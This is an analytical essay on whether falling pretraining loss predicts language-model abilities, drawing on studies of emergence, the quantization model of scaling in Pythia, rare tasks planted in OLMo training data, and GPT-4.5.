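The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) accepts most of this reasoning. It grants that loss will keep falling with more computing power and data, that it might approach the entropy of text, and that a model which had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. It disputes only that models become more capable fast enough for this to matter. The post suggests that most of the important abilities might depend on eliminating a "very last tiny sliver of loss", which could be detected only with vastly larger test sets than anyone uses.

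This objection implies that if the last bits are the deepest, as Gwern concludes, they also take the largest increases in model size to learn. On the image models' curve, each halving of the reducible loss takes about 200 times as many parameters.

As evidence, nost pointed out that GPT-3, when prompted with examples, matched BERT-Large approximately on many language tasks, although BERT-Large was 500 times smaller and researchers had fine-tuned it for each task. Either prompting had hidden much of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had helped little. Larger models seemed to nost to make the same mistakes as small ones, only less often. The post is an unfinished draft, and nost no longer endorsed all of it when publishing it. In an added note, nost mentions preliminary results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, in which some abilities did appear suddenly at around 100 billion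 parameters.

In the comments, another blogger, janus, offered an explanation for such jumps. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. The table shows the chance of finishing the task for different chances of getting each token right, and the loss that corresponds to each.

| Chance that a token is acceptable | Corresponding loss in nats | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
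| 90% | 0.105 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 90% |

The last improvement lowers the loss by only 0.009 nats per token, but it makes a system that usually fails usually succeed. In reply, nost observed that ordinary writing also takes many steps, yet it improves smoothly with scale. The effect is large only when the success rate at each step passes through the right range, which might explain why arithmetic improved so abruptly.

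In janus's example, the late gains could make a derivation possible by making every step in it slightly more reliable. Unlike in Gwern's example, they need not fall on a few rare tokens that contain the insight. A sudden gain in research ability would therefore be weak evidence that a model had just learned the research-relevant tokens.

### Equal loss, equal scores

None of these arguments lets us predict the loss at which an ability appears, so we have to measure it. A commenter in the forum thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* noted that there is no obvious reason a model should be useful at 0.80 bits per character on a standard test text but largely useless at 0.90.

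Henighan and colleagues made one such connection in mathematics. They trained models on computer-generated problems and tested them on harder ones than any in the training data. Models of different sizes with equal training loss did about equally well on the harder problems. They calculated this loss only on the answer tokens, though, so ordinary text could not dilute it.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran the corresponding experiment using the loss on all tokens. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of each main model about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on these copies.

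The scores for all three model sizes lay on the same curve when plotted against loss. A small model that had trained for a long time scored the same as a large one that had reached the same loss sooner. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the rank correlation between score and loss was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every fall in loss brought a higher score.

Scores on four tests followed a different pattern. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed near 25 percent, the level of guessing, until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then accuracy rose. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and on the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, scores began to improve at about the same loss. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all of them stayed near chance on these four tests.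 The results from those 28 models alone would have given no sign that lower loss would eventually help with mathematics.

Earlier critics had argued that such jumps are artefacts of scoring answers as either right or wrong. Du and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that each model gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability can rise gradually, but it also stayed flat while the loss was above the threshold.

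These results are good evidence that exam scores track the average loss by correlation. As Du and colleagues point out, an exam answer depends on the loss on that answer, which is different from the average over the whole training text. The average still predicted the scores, and even a loss computed on both languages together predicted performance in each. Exam questions are far easier than research, but the results show that an ability can depend on very few tokens and still follow the average closely.

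Du and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher loss and present at lower loss. This definition is less useful for forecasting, because the threshold is unknown until some model has crossed it. Du and colleagues do not claim that further thresholds exist. Where the loss has nearly levelled off, a small error in the threshold also causes a large error in the predicted model size. Suppose an ability appeared on the image models' curve at a reducible loss of 0.10 nats. Reaching that loss would take about 3 billion parameters, while reaching 0.09 would take about 7 billion.

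### Equal loss, unequal ability

The common curve that Du and colleagues found holds for one training corpus, one tokenizer and one architecture. They found similar curves within the LLaMA and Pythia model families.

Du and colleagues also cite studies in which the relation between pretraining loss and performance did not hold. Tay and colleagues found that models with different architectures could reach the same pretraining loss and then perform differently after fine-tuning. Shin and colleagues changed the pretraining corpus and found that models with low perplexity were not always good at learning from examples in a prompt. A theory by Liu and colleagues explains how models with equal loss can differ after fine-tuning, but it applies only close to the lowest possible loss. Du and colleagues considered the theory irrelevant to the language models of their time because those models were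 far from that minimum. The larger image models were much nearer to it, which makes it more credible that size improved the ImageNet result in ways that the pixel loss did not reflect.

A study of word frequencies gives another reason for caution. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared how often words occur in a training corpus and in a benchmark. Their measure is

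UCE = −Σ Q(w) · log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the benchmark and P(w) its frequency in the corpus. The value is low when the benchmark's common words are also common in the corpus. It ignores word order and requires no language model.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different corpora, using the same training recipe. On all ten benchmarks, a lower value went with higher accuracy. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus with a reputation for high quality, gave the best results on science questions. It did worse than the older C4 corpus on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of common sense, and its words also matched those tests less well.

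Corpora differ in more than their words, so the team also selected documents within a single corpus. They ranked the documents in DCLM, a large web corpus, by how well their words matched seven target tests. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on the best-matching 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent, or on the whole corpus, using 70 billion tokens for each model. Accuracy on the target tests rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit drop in the measure, and the relationship was almost perfectly linear. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend.

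Selecting documents by their words also selects their subjects, so some of the gain may reflect real knowledge. But the gain did not extend to the other tests, and a forecaster who saw only the target scores could mistake it for a general improvement. The finding may help explain the irregular trends in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. But it applies to tests where the model picks the most likely of several given answers, and may not hold for tasks that require long reasoning.

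### GPT-4.5 and the purchase of more pretraining

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 was an expensive practical test of whether lower pretraining loss improves a model's abilities. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model to date and credits larger-scale pretraining with improving its pattern recognition and "creative insights" without reasoning, meaning without working through a problem at length before answering. The test didn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the *GPT-4.5 System Card* also describes new supervision techniques, fine-tuning and training on human feedback.

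The notes *GPT 4.5* quote an OpenAI staff member as saying that test loss falls predictably with scale and that "Lower test loss means greater intelligence" in intangible and mysterious ways. The staff also say that their best test text is OpenAI's own internal code, which a model can't have memorised because they know it isn't public. So the loss they trust most is measured on one kind of demanding text, not averaged over everything the model reads.

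Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". Chen considered its improvement in line with what the company expected from another order of magnitude of scale, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in a post quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks".

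Data Phoenix's *OpenAI releases the long-awaited GPT-4.5 Orion, its last non-chain-of-thought model* compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o (an earlier general model) and o3-mini (a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason). SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, problems solved | 30.7% | 38% | 61% (high setting) |
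| SimpleQA, rate of made-up answers | 59.8% | 37.1% | 80.3% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in both tests, and more on facts than on software. On software problems it was far behind o3-mini, which is 50 times cheaper according to tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The pattern partly fits Gwern's worry that a larger model would mostly absorb facts. o3-mini's skill at software is also an example of an ability that a developer added in later stages of training.

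The comparison does not show that the extra pretraining was wasted. GPT-4.5 and o3-mini differ in their training after pretraining and in how much computation they use for each answer, and OpenAI's statements don't include a loss for either model. A fairer test would be to train GPT-4.5 to reason in the same way and then compare the two. Chen described pretraining and reasoning as separate ways the company could scale.

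In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition is based on the work a system completes and sets no target for the loss.

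## Which tokens make up the loss in the Pythia models

Finding which tokens a late improvement in average loss came from requires recording the loss on each token separately. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* for the Pythia models, each trained on about 300 billion tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. They wanted to explain why the average loss falls smoothly while particular abilities often appear suddenly. In their theory, a model learns common skills before rare ones, an order from common to rare that the later *Effective Frontiers* also uses. The model would therefore learn rare skills, possibly including scientific insight, near the end.

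### Skills in order of use

Michaud and colleagues call these skills quanta, after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum might be the ability to recall a single fact or to carry out a procedure such as addition. The researchers assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and that the frequencies with which quanta are needed to predict text follow a power law.

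In the simplest version, each token depends on at most one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the token's loss from b to a. The k-th most used quantum helps on a fraction of all tokens equal to

p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1), a value of the Riemann zeta function, makes the fractions add up to 1. A model that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on most tokens and an extra b − a on every token that needs a later quantum:

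L(n) = a + (b − a) · (p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. Here a is the irreducible loss, and the reducible loss falls as n^(−α). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, so the reducible loss falls with model size with the same exponent. If a model must see a fixed number of examples before it learns a quantum, the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is slightly smaller.

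Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, in each of which a small network had to compute whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the power law above with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average fell smoothly. The mechanism can therefore produce a scaling law, although the fit was loose. The exponent over training time was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the network learned rare subtasks sooner than expected. A subtask 1,000 times rarer than another took about 270 times as long to learn, instead of the predicted 1,000 times.

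### The loss on 10 million tokens

The seven Pythia models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. Michaud and colleagues recorded each model's loss on about 10 million test tokens from The Pile. They found that the average loss of the six smallest models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083. They left the largest model out of this estimate because it did not fit the curve.

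Tokens with losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but they added almost nothing to the average loss. Most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 6.9 nats), depending on the model's size. At those losses, the model gave the actual next token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

Boilerplate therefore dominates the average less than the make-up of the text suggests. A model that already predicts boilerplate well has little loss left to remove there. If a model gives a probability of 1 percent to a result such as "RNA" in a sentence about a new enzyme, that token has a loss of 6.6 bits, which is in the range that matters most. But many other tokens are in that range too. If a fifth of all tokens were in it, insight tokens with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would make up 1 in 20,000 of them. The rest would include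 the first words of sentences and the names of people not mentioned earlier in the text. No model could predict most of these well, and the distribution does not separate the loss that a better model could remove from the loss that would remain.

The distribution also gives a rough idea of how noisy an average loss is. If 60 percent of tokens had no loss and 40 percent had a loss of 5 nats, the average would be 2 nats and the standard deviation about 2.4. Paired differences between two models should vary less than that. Even if they varied as much, detecting the illustrative improvement of 0.00003 nats from insight tokens would take about 60 billion test tokens instead of 10 billion.

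### Abrupt and gradual tokens

In the Pythia models, the loss on most tokens falls at several model sizes, but on some tokens it drops sharply at one size. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a token monogenic if one quantum determines its loss, and polygenic if several quanta each lower it a little. If every token were monogenic, each token's loss would drop at one model size and stay flat at all others. The losses would then form two groups, one for learned tokens and one for unlearned ones, which the Pythia losses do not.

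These terms presuppose that quanta exist. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a theory of smooth learning might be simpler. They also warn that the sharp drops in loss could be noise, because they did not have several training runs with different random seeds at each model size to check whether the drops remain when the loss is averaged over seeds.

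Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, compared runs with different seeds, but they followed tokens during training, not across model sizes. In their examples from three runs, the same token's loss drops at about the same time and in about the same way in each run. This makes noise a less likely explanation for such drops.

Wang and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss to find when most of the drop happened. Their study covered more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They could reconstruct how quickly the average loss fell from the distribution of these times and one typical shape for the drop. The method doesn't prove that learning is discrete, because an S-shaped curve assumes one main drop per token. They describe the method as a simple way to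 locate that drop in noisy data.

### What the late skills add up to

Under the quantization model, the exponent of 0.083 determines both how rare the late quanta are and how much loss they account for in total. The table gives both for three positions on the list. "Learnable loss" means b − a, the difference in loss between a model with no quanta and one with all of them.

| Position on the list | How often text uses this quantum | Learnable loss beyond it |
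|---|---|---|
| 1,000th | 1 token in 22,000 | 54% |
| 1 millionth | 1 token in 40 million | 30% |
| 1 billionth | 1 token in 70 billion | 17% |

The millionth quantum helps on about 2.5 tokens in 100 million. If it lowers the loss on each of them by 3 nats, learning it lowers the average by 0.000000075 nats. Even with a standard deviation of only 1 nat, detecting that change would take about 1.6 quadrillion test tokens, 270 times the size of Dolma 3 Mix, the training text of Olmo 3. Together, however, the quanta beyond the millionth account for about 30 percent of the learnable loss.

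This tail contains obscure facts and names as well as research insight, because a quantum can be a politician's birthplace or a method of proof. If a model grows from one million learned quanta to ten million, the unlearned share of the learnable loss falls from 30.3 to 25.0 percent. If one in a thousand of the new quanta is useful for research, and these come up as often as the others, they account for about 0.005 of the 5.3 percentage points. A model that learned none of these research quanta would have almost the same average loss.

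As a group, insight tokens may be more common than the millionth quantum. If one skill were enough to predict them all and they made up 1 token in 100,000, that skill would be about the 4,000th on the list, and models would learn it early. But understanding enzymes helps little with number theory, so insight probably consists of a great many skills, each much rarer.

The 30 percent figure is very sensitive to the exponent. Michaud and colleagues appear to have fitted their exponent of 0.083 to the total loss, but their formula describes only the reducible part. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law has a separate term for irreducible loss, and its exponent for model size is 0.34. With that exponent, the quanta beyond the millionth would hold only 0.8 percent of the reducible loss.

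Michaud and colleagues also tried to measure the frequencies of the quanta more directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and computed the gradient for each, which shows how training on that token would adjust the model's parameters. They then clustered tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model predicts them by the same internal mechanism. One cluster, for example, contained numbers that continue a sequence.

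With α at 0.083, the frequency of a quantum should fall with its rank k as k^(−1.08). Cluster sizes fell roughly as k^(−1.24). Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two values compatible. When they applied the method to the artificial problem, where the true exponent was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

An exponent of −1.24 would leave 3 percent of the learnable loss beyond the millionth quantum. Changing the exponent by up to 0.2 in either direction gives shares from 0.2 to 56 percent, so the clusters hardly constrain the size of the tail. They also contain only skills that a very small model already has. The 10,000 tokens were very unlikely to include a use of any quantum as rare as the millionth.

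### Whether the rarest skills come last

Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help a model predict its training text. That estimate would be a more direct guide to research ability than the average loss. But like any inference from frequency, it can fail if a rare derivation step needs only common skills.

Suppose a step in a derivation requires two independent skills, one needed at 1 token in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10,000. Both are then needed together at only 1 token in 10 million. With α at 0.083, a single quantum that rare would be about the 280,000th on the list, but the rarer skill is about the 475th. If a model can combine skills without further training, it can take the step once it has learned the 475th quantum. Wang and colleagues make the same assumption in a theoretical appendix, where a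 token becomes easy once the model has learned the last of the regularities that token depends on.

However, combining skills may itself take training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites research in which language models mastered component tasks before the tasks composed of them, and research in which composition leads to "domino" effects, with one skill following another. The original theory does not include such links, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it for treating skills as independent contributions that add up. Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that quanta might form a hierarchy in which some depend on others.

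Difficulty also affects the order in which a model learns tasks. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which adapts the quantization model to compare architectures, each task has its own threshold, the number of relevant examples a model needs before it can learn the task. If a task needs 100 examples and occurs at 1 token in 10 million, a billion tokens are enough. A task that is 1,000 times more common but needs a million examples takes ten billion tokens.

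To remove differences in frequency, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems of ten lengths, all equally common, and counted the loss only on the answer. The model still learned the short problems first and the long ones last. On this task at least, the number of operations in a problem was enough to determine the order of learning.

On ordinary text, the loss also dropped earlier on average for common tokens than for rare ones. It dropped earlier for tokens that the model could predict from a few preceding words than for those that required a long context, and it dropped latest for tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context. These tendencies may overlap, since some rare words may be predictable only from a long context.

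The loss dropped first on tokens from books, scientific papers and general web pages, then on mathematics, and last on explicit reasoning, answers to questions and code. Papers are mostly ordinary prose, so their early drop isn't evidence that models acquire insight early. Text that spells out reasoning is closer to the steps of a derivation, and models learned it late. The typical size of the drop was within 5 percent of the overall figure for every kind of text listed. This supports the quantization model's simplification that learning a quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount.

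All these results are averages over large groups of tokens, and the loss on a token in a statement of a discovery may differ from its group's average. Researchers can vary frequency more directly by adding rare tasks to a model's training data, as some have done with OLMo models.

### Rival explanations of the smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues presented their theory in 2023 as a set of conjectures, and some later papers extend it without testing whether language models learn quanta. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to models that train repeatedly on the same documents because text is scarce. In that version, repetition creates no new rare skills, and the number of skills a model learns depends on both its size and the amount of distinct text it trains on. The 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia would contain about 7,500 uses of the millionth quantum.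 The theory does not specify how many examples a model needs to learn a quantum, so it is unclear whether 7,500 is enough.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* explains the curve without a ranked list of skills. In this theory, more data helps because it lets a model make use of words further back in the text. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). A corpus of P tokens reveals such a correlation only if it is stronger than the sampling noise, which is about P^(−1/2). The greatest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls toward the irreducible loss as n^(−γ), where n is now the length of usable context. Together these relations give

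reducible loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The paper estimates β from counts of token pairs and γ from the losses of trained models at different context lengths. It does this for TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

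Models trained from scratch on each collection followed the predicted slopes, within the margin of error, over most of the range tested. This is a harder test than Michaud and colleagues ran on language models, because they took α from the loss curve that their theory was meant to explain, and their separate estimate from clusters was very imprecise. For Pythia, an α of 0.083 implies an exponent of 0.077 over training time, but they measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06.

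If usable context limits how fast models learn, they will learn a research step late when it depends on something far back in the text, even if the skills it requires are common. With the exponents in the table, a tenfold increase in usable context requires 58 to 76 times as much training text. The experiments reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while a proof can rely on a definition from several pages earlier. The paper leaves open whether the same mechanism operates at the scale of the largest models.

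A power law in the loss is weak evidence for a power law in the skills behind it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites experiments with random walks on graphs in which the loss followed a power law although nothing in the data did. In *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, Gokhale (2023) derives scaling laws by describing the network as moving in a random walk from one internal algorithm to another. Its speed depends on the barriers between its current algorithm and better ones. If so, how often a skill appears in text would not be enough to predict when a model learns it.

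## Rare tasks planted in the training data of OLMo models

It is hard to measure how often ordinary text requires a particular skill, because the same skill can appear in many forms. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by inventing two tasks that almost certainly don't appear in ordinary text and adding them to the training data of OLMo models at frequencies they chose. They could then check whether models with the same average loss on ordinary text had learned a rare task equally well.

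### Two invented tasks

The researchers picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. Each example of the comparison task has two of these tokens followed by a label. In "address analyze pony", the label "pony" means that "address" has a lower number than "analyze". Otherwise the label would be "provisional". The model isn't given the numbers, so it has to learn the order from the examples. In the modular addition task, the label is the token whose number equals the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more.

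The 100 tokens form 10,000 ordered pairs, so each task has 10,000 examples. Half went into the training data and half served as a test. A model that had only memorised its training examples would get about 50 percent of the unseen comparisons right and about 1 percent of the unseen additions.

Huang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of Dolma, a public collection of text. They planted each example by replacing the first four tokens of a training sequence with the example and an end-of-document marker.

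Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also answered unseen pairs correctly, so they had learned the rule as well as the examples. In modular addition, only the larger models that were trained on the task often enough showed "grokking", in which a model first memorises its examples and learns the rule much later. In the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction in the activity of the first layer that encoded a token's place in the order. Altering the activity along this direction changed the model's answer as predicted in 96 percent of cases.

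The researchers also looked at two similar skills that models learn from Dolma itself: naming a larger number after a phrase such as "it has increased from 20 to", and adding two numbers below 100. They estimated a lower bound on how often each occurs in the text. The models learned the planted comparison task and the two natural skills in order of frequency, which suggests that the planted task was not unusual.

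### How rare the tasks were

A batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. In the comparison runs, each batch contained 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens. One example per batch is therefore 2.4 examples per 10 million tokens, the figure the paper gives. The paper's lowest frequency, 2.4 examples per 100 million tokens, is one example every ten batches.

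The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the highest frequency: 0.0078 and roughly 1,000 examples per batch. The second figure also appears in The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss*. But 1,000 examples in a batch of 4.2 million tokens is a frequency of 0.00024. A frequency of 0.0078 would require about 33,000 examples per batch, or 32 in every sequence, while the method puts an example only at the start of a sequence.

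The two units may have been mixed up. If every sequence had 512 tokens and began with a four-token example, the examples would make up 4/512, or 0.0078, of the text. The researchers used 512-token sequences in a different experiment. The discrepancy does not affect the low frequencies, where model size made the most difference.

The table converts the frequencies for the comparison task. The third column assumes that there are 50,000 batches and that each of the 5,000 training examples is equally likely to be chosen. The last column assumes that a model starts by guessing between the two labels, with a loss of ln 2 (0.69 nats), and ends by always being right.

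| Examples per batch | Examples per token | Times each training example appears | Drop in average training loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00024 | 10,000 | 0.00017 |
| 100 | 0.000024 | 1,000 | 0.000017 |
| 10 | 0.0000024 | 100 | 0.0000017 |
| 1 | 0.00000024 | 10 | 0.00000017 |
| 1 every ten batches | 0.000000024 | 1 | 0.000000017 |

At one example per batch, learning the comparison perfectly lowers the average loss by 0.00000017 nats. With the spread of 1 nat assumed earlier, detecting this drop would take about 330 trillion test tokens containing planted examples at the same rate, nearly 1,600 times as much text as the models trained on.

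Learning the format of the examples reduces the loss more than learning the comparison does. A model that assigned equal probability to each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8 nats on the label. Even if training reduced the loss on each of the four tokens by that much, the average loss would fall by only 0.00001 nats.

### Why small models lose rare tasks

Huang and colleagues studied the mechanism in a much simpler network that learned up to 32 artificial tasks at once. Each task has several features of different strengths, where the strength of a feature is the amount of error the network removes from that task by learning it. A network with room for N features reaches the lowest average loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility:

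utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose three tasks have frequencies in the ratio 1 : 1/4 : 1/9, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A network with room for ten features gets the lowest average loss by using eight for the first task, two for the second and none for the third, although the third task makes up 8 percent of the data. The network could represent the third task, but only by giving up features that reduce the average loss more.

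The trained networks followed this order closely. When some tasks were more complex than others, frequency alone no longer predicted the order, but frequency times strength still did. The researchers extended some runs from 100,000 steps to a million, but the error on tasks that had not fitted into a network stayed near that of a network that had learned nothing about them.

The second part of the explanation is forgetting. A network learns a little about a rare task each time it trains on an example, but later examples of common tasks adjust the same parameters and can undo the change. This interference is at most proportional to the square root of the remaining error on the common tasks. A large network can reduce that error to nearly zero, and then training on the common tasks hardly disturbs what it has learned about the rare one.

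The simplest case is one neuron that two unrelated tasks compete for. If an example of the rare task turns the neuron slightly toward that task, G updates from the common task reduce the turn to about

e^(−2ηG)

of its original size, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, about 82 percent of the turn would be left after 100 updates and 14 percent after 1,000.

This explanation implies that the gaps between examples matter as well as their number. In the simple network, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, which kept the total frequency the same. Longer gaps worsened learning at every network size, but far more in narrow networks. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch of examples and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to keep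 improving.

They repeated the test with OLMo models by planting one example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps between these batches made almost no difference, but longer ones left the models with a higher loss on the task. Frequency can't explain this, because it was the same in every run. But forgetting may not be the whole explanation. A hundred examples in one batch produce a single update to the model instead of a hundred separate ones, which could slow learning even if the model forgot nothing.

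Gradient measurements give more direct evidence of interference. The researchers calculated the direction that would most improve the comparison task, using the first-layer neurons that mattered most for it. They compared each batch's gradient with this direction on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

On batches that contained planted examples, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09, so it pushed these neurons back and forth along the direction that the task needed. In the billion-parameter model, the similarity for ordinary text was almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02. Geometry alone would produce some of this difference, since two random directions are more likely to be similar in a smaller space.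 That is compatible with the explanation that small models have too little room to keep tasks separate.

Marek, Cho and Qiu (2026) found a related limit in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained small models on English and Spanish, then on Spanish alone. Forgetting nearly disappeared when the models rehearsed text they had generated themselves, except in a model already close to its capacity. That model could absorb new information only by overwriting what it had already learned.

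### Equal general loss, unequal skill

An appendix to *Why Larger Models Learn More* has the comparison most relevant to forecasts from average loss. Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the planted task against its general loss, which they measured on held-out text from the web corpus C4. C4 almost certainly contains no planted examples, so the general loss did not include the planted task, and any relation between the two losses had to be a correlation.

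At 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, so a model's general loss was enough to estimate how well it had learned the planted task, whatever its size. Larger models needed less text to reach the same point on the curve.

At one example per batch, the models no longer followed a common curve of task loss against general loss. Larger models had a lower task loss than smaller models with the same general loss. The smaller models left the curve one after another, and their task losses levelled off at different values.

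A small model needs more text than a large one to reach the same general loss, so the smaller models in this comparison had trained on more planted examples but still did worse. Larger models also did better at this frequency than smaller ones trained with the same amount of compute.

This result seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss got the same exam scores regardless of size. Both results can be true if the exams draw on skills common enough for every model in that study to learn. Their main models were also far larger than the smallest OLMo models, which were the first to fall behind. Du and colleagues also note that when a model has seen nothing like a question in training, its loss on the answer often depends on factors beyond the training loss, such as the number of parameters.

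Du and colleagues found one exception to their common curve. In the published LLaMA results, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. This is the opposite of the OLMo pattern, and they suspect that smoothing in the published charts caused the exception.

In an earlier experiment, ability also differed in ways that loss did not reflect, but at the other end of the loss curve. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in missing tokens in artificial text. Because they had generated the text, they knew its irreducible loss exactly. For text from a simple random grammar, it was 3.196 nats per token.

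Among models that had practically reached this floor, the larger ones still did better when used to classify hidden features of the sentences, such as a word's grammatical role. A single model also kept improving at this after its loss stopped falling. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training algorithm, which tends to find "flat" parameter settings among those with the lowest loss. Small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss at these settings, which turned out to be more useful for other tasks.

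The OLMo result appeared in models whose general loss was still falling, so it is not limited to models near their minimum loss. The OLMo experiment also tested a skill that helped the models predict their training data, while Liu and colleagues tested how well a model's internal features worked for a new purpose.

### From planted tasks to research insight

The OLMo evidence comes from one training pipeline and from models far smaller than those that companies now use for research. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger models or extreme frequencies, and they present their account as a complement to other explanations of scaling. All five model sizes started with the same learning rate, 0.0003. Small models usually do best with a higher rate than large ones, so the shared rate may have limited their performance. This could bias the comparison in either direction,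 because Marek and colleagues found that low learning rates reduce forgetting but also slow learning.

The frequency at which results stopped following the common curve presumably depends on model size, the amount of training and the difficulty of the task. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might learn a task that appears once per batch as easily as the OLMo models learned one that appeared ten times per batch. The result therefore does not show that today's largest models lack any particular rare skill.

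As with the planted tasks, general loss may stop being a sufficient guide for insight tokens if each skill needed to predict them is rare enough. At an illustrative rate of 1 insight token in 100,000, a single skill that predicted them all would come up about 42 times per batch, in the range where general loss was a good guide at every model size. If a thousand separate skills shared those tokens equally, each would come up about once in 24 batches, less often than any task in the experiment. A task planted at the lowest frequency appears about as often as the millionth skill in the power-law account of the Pythia models.

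The comparison task uses an arbitrary numbering of unrelated words, so nothing else in the training data helps with it. A rare step in a proof may be easier to learn because it uses algebra and logic that also appear in more common text. Training on that text may strengthen the skill instead of erasing it.

In other respects, the planted tasks are much easier than scientific discovery. Each has a fixed three-token form, a single rule and 5,000 training examples, and at one example per batch the model sees each example about ten times. A discovery has no set form, and its text contains far fewer than 5,000 worked examples of the same rule. The test also only requires applying a known rule to new pairs, so a model could pass it perfectly and still be unable to find a rule that nobody had written down.

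The result matters for Epoch AI's forecast because a developer can reach the same loss with models of different sizes. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla law, with the constants published in 2022, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens has the same predicted loss as one with 20 billion parameters and about 4.3 trillion tokens. The forecast assigns both the same horizon. If the OLMo pattern holds at that scale, the larger model would be better at sufficiently rare skills, although it was trained on only a third as much text.

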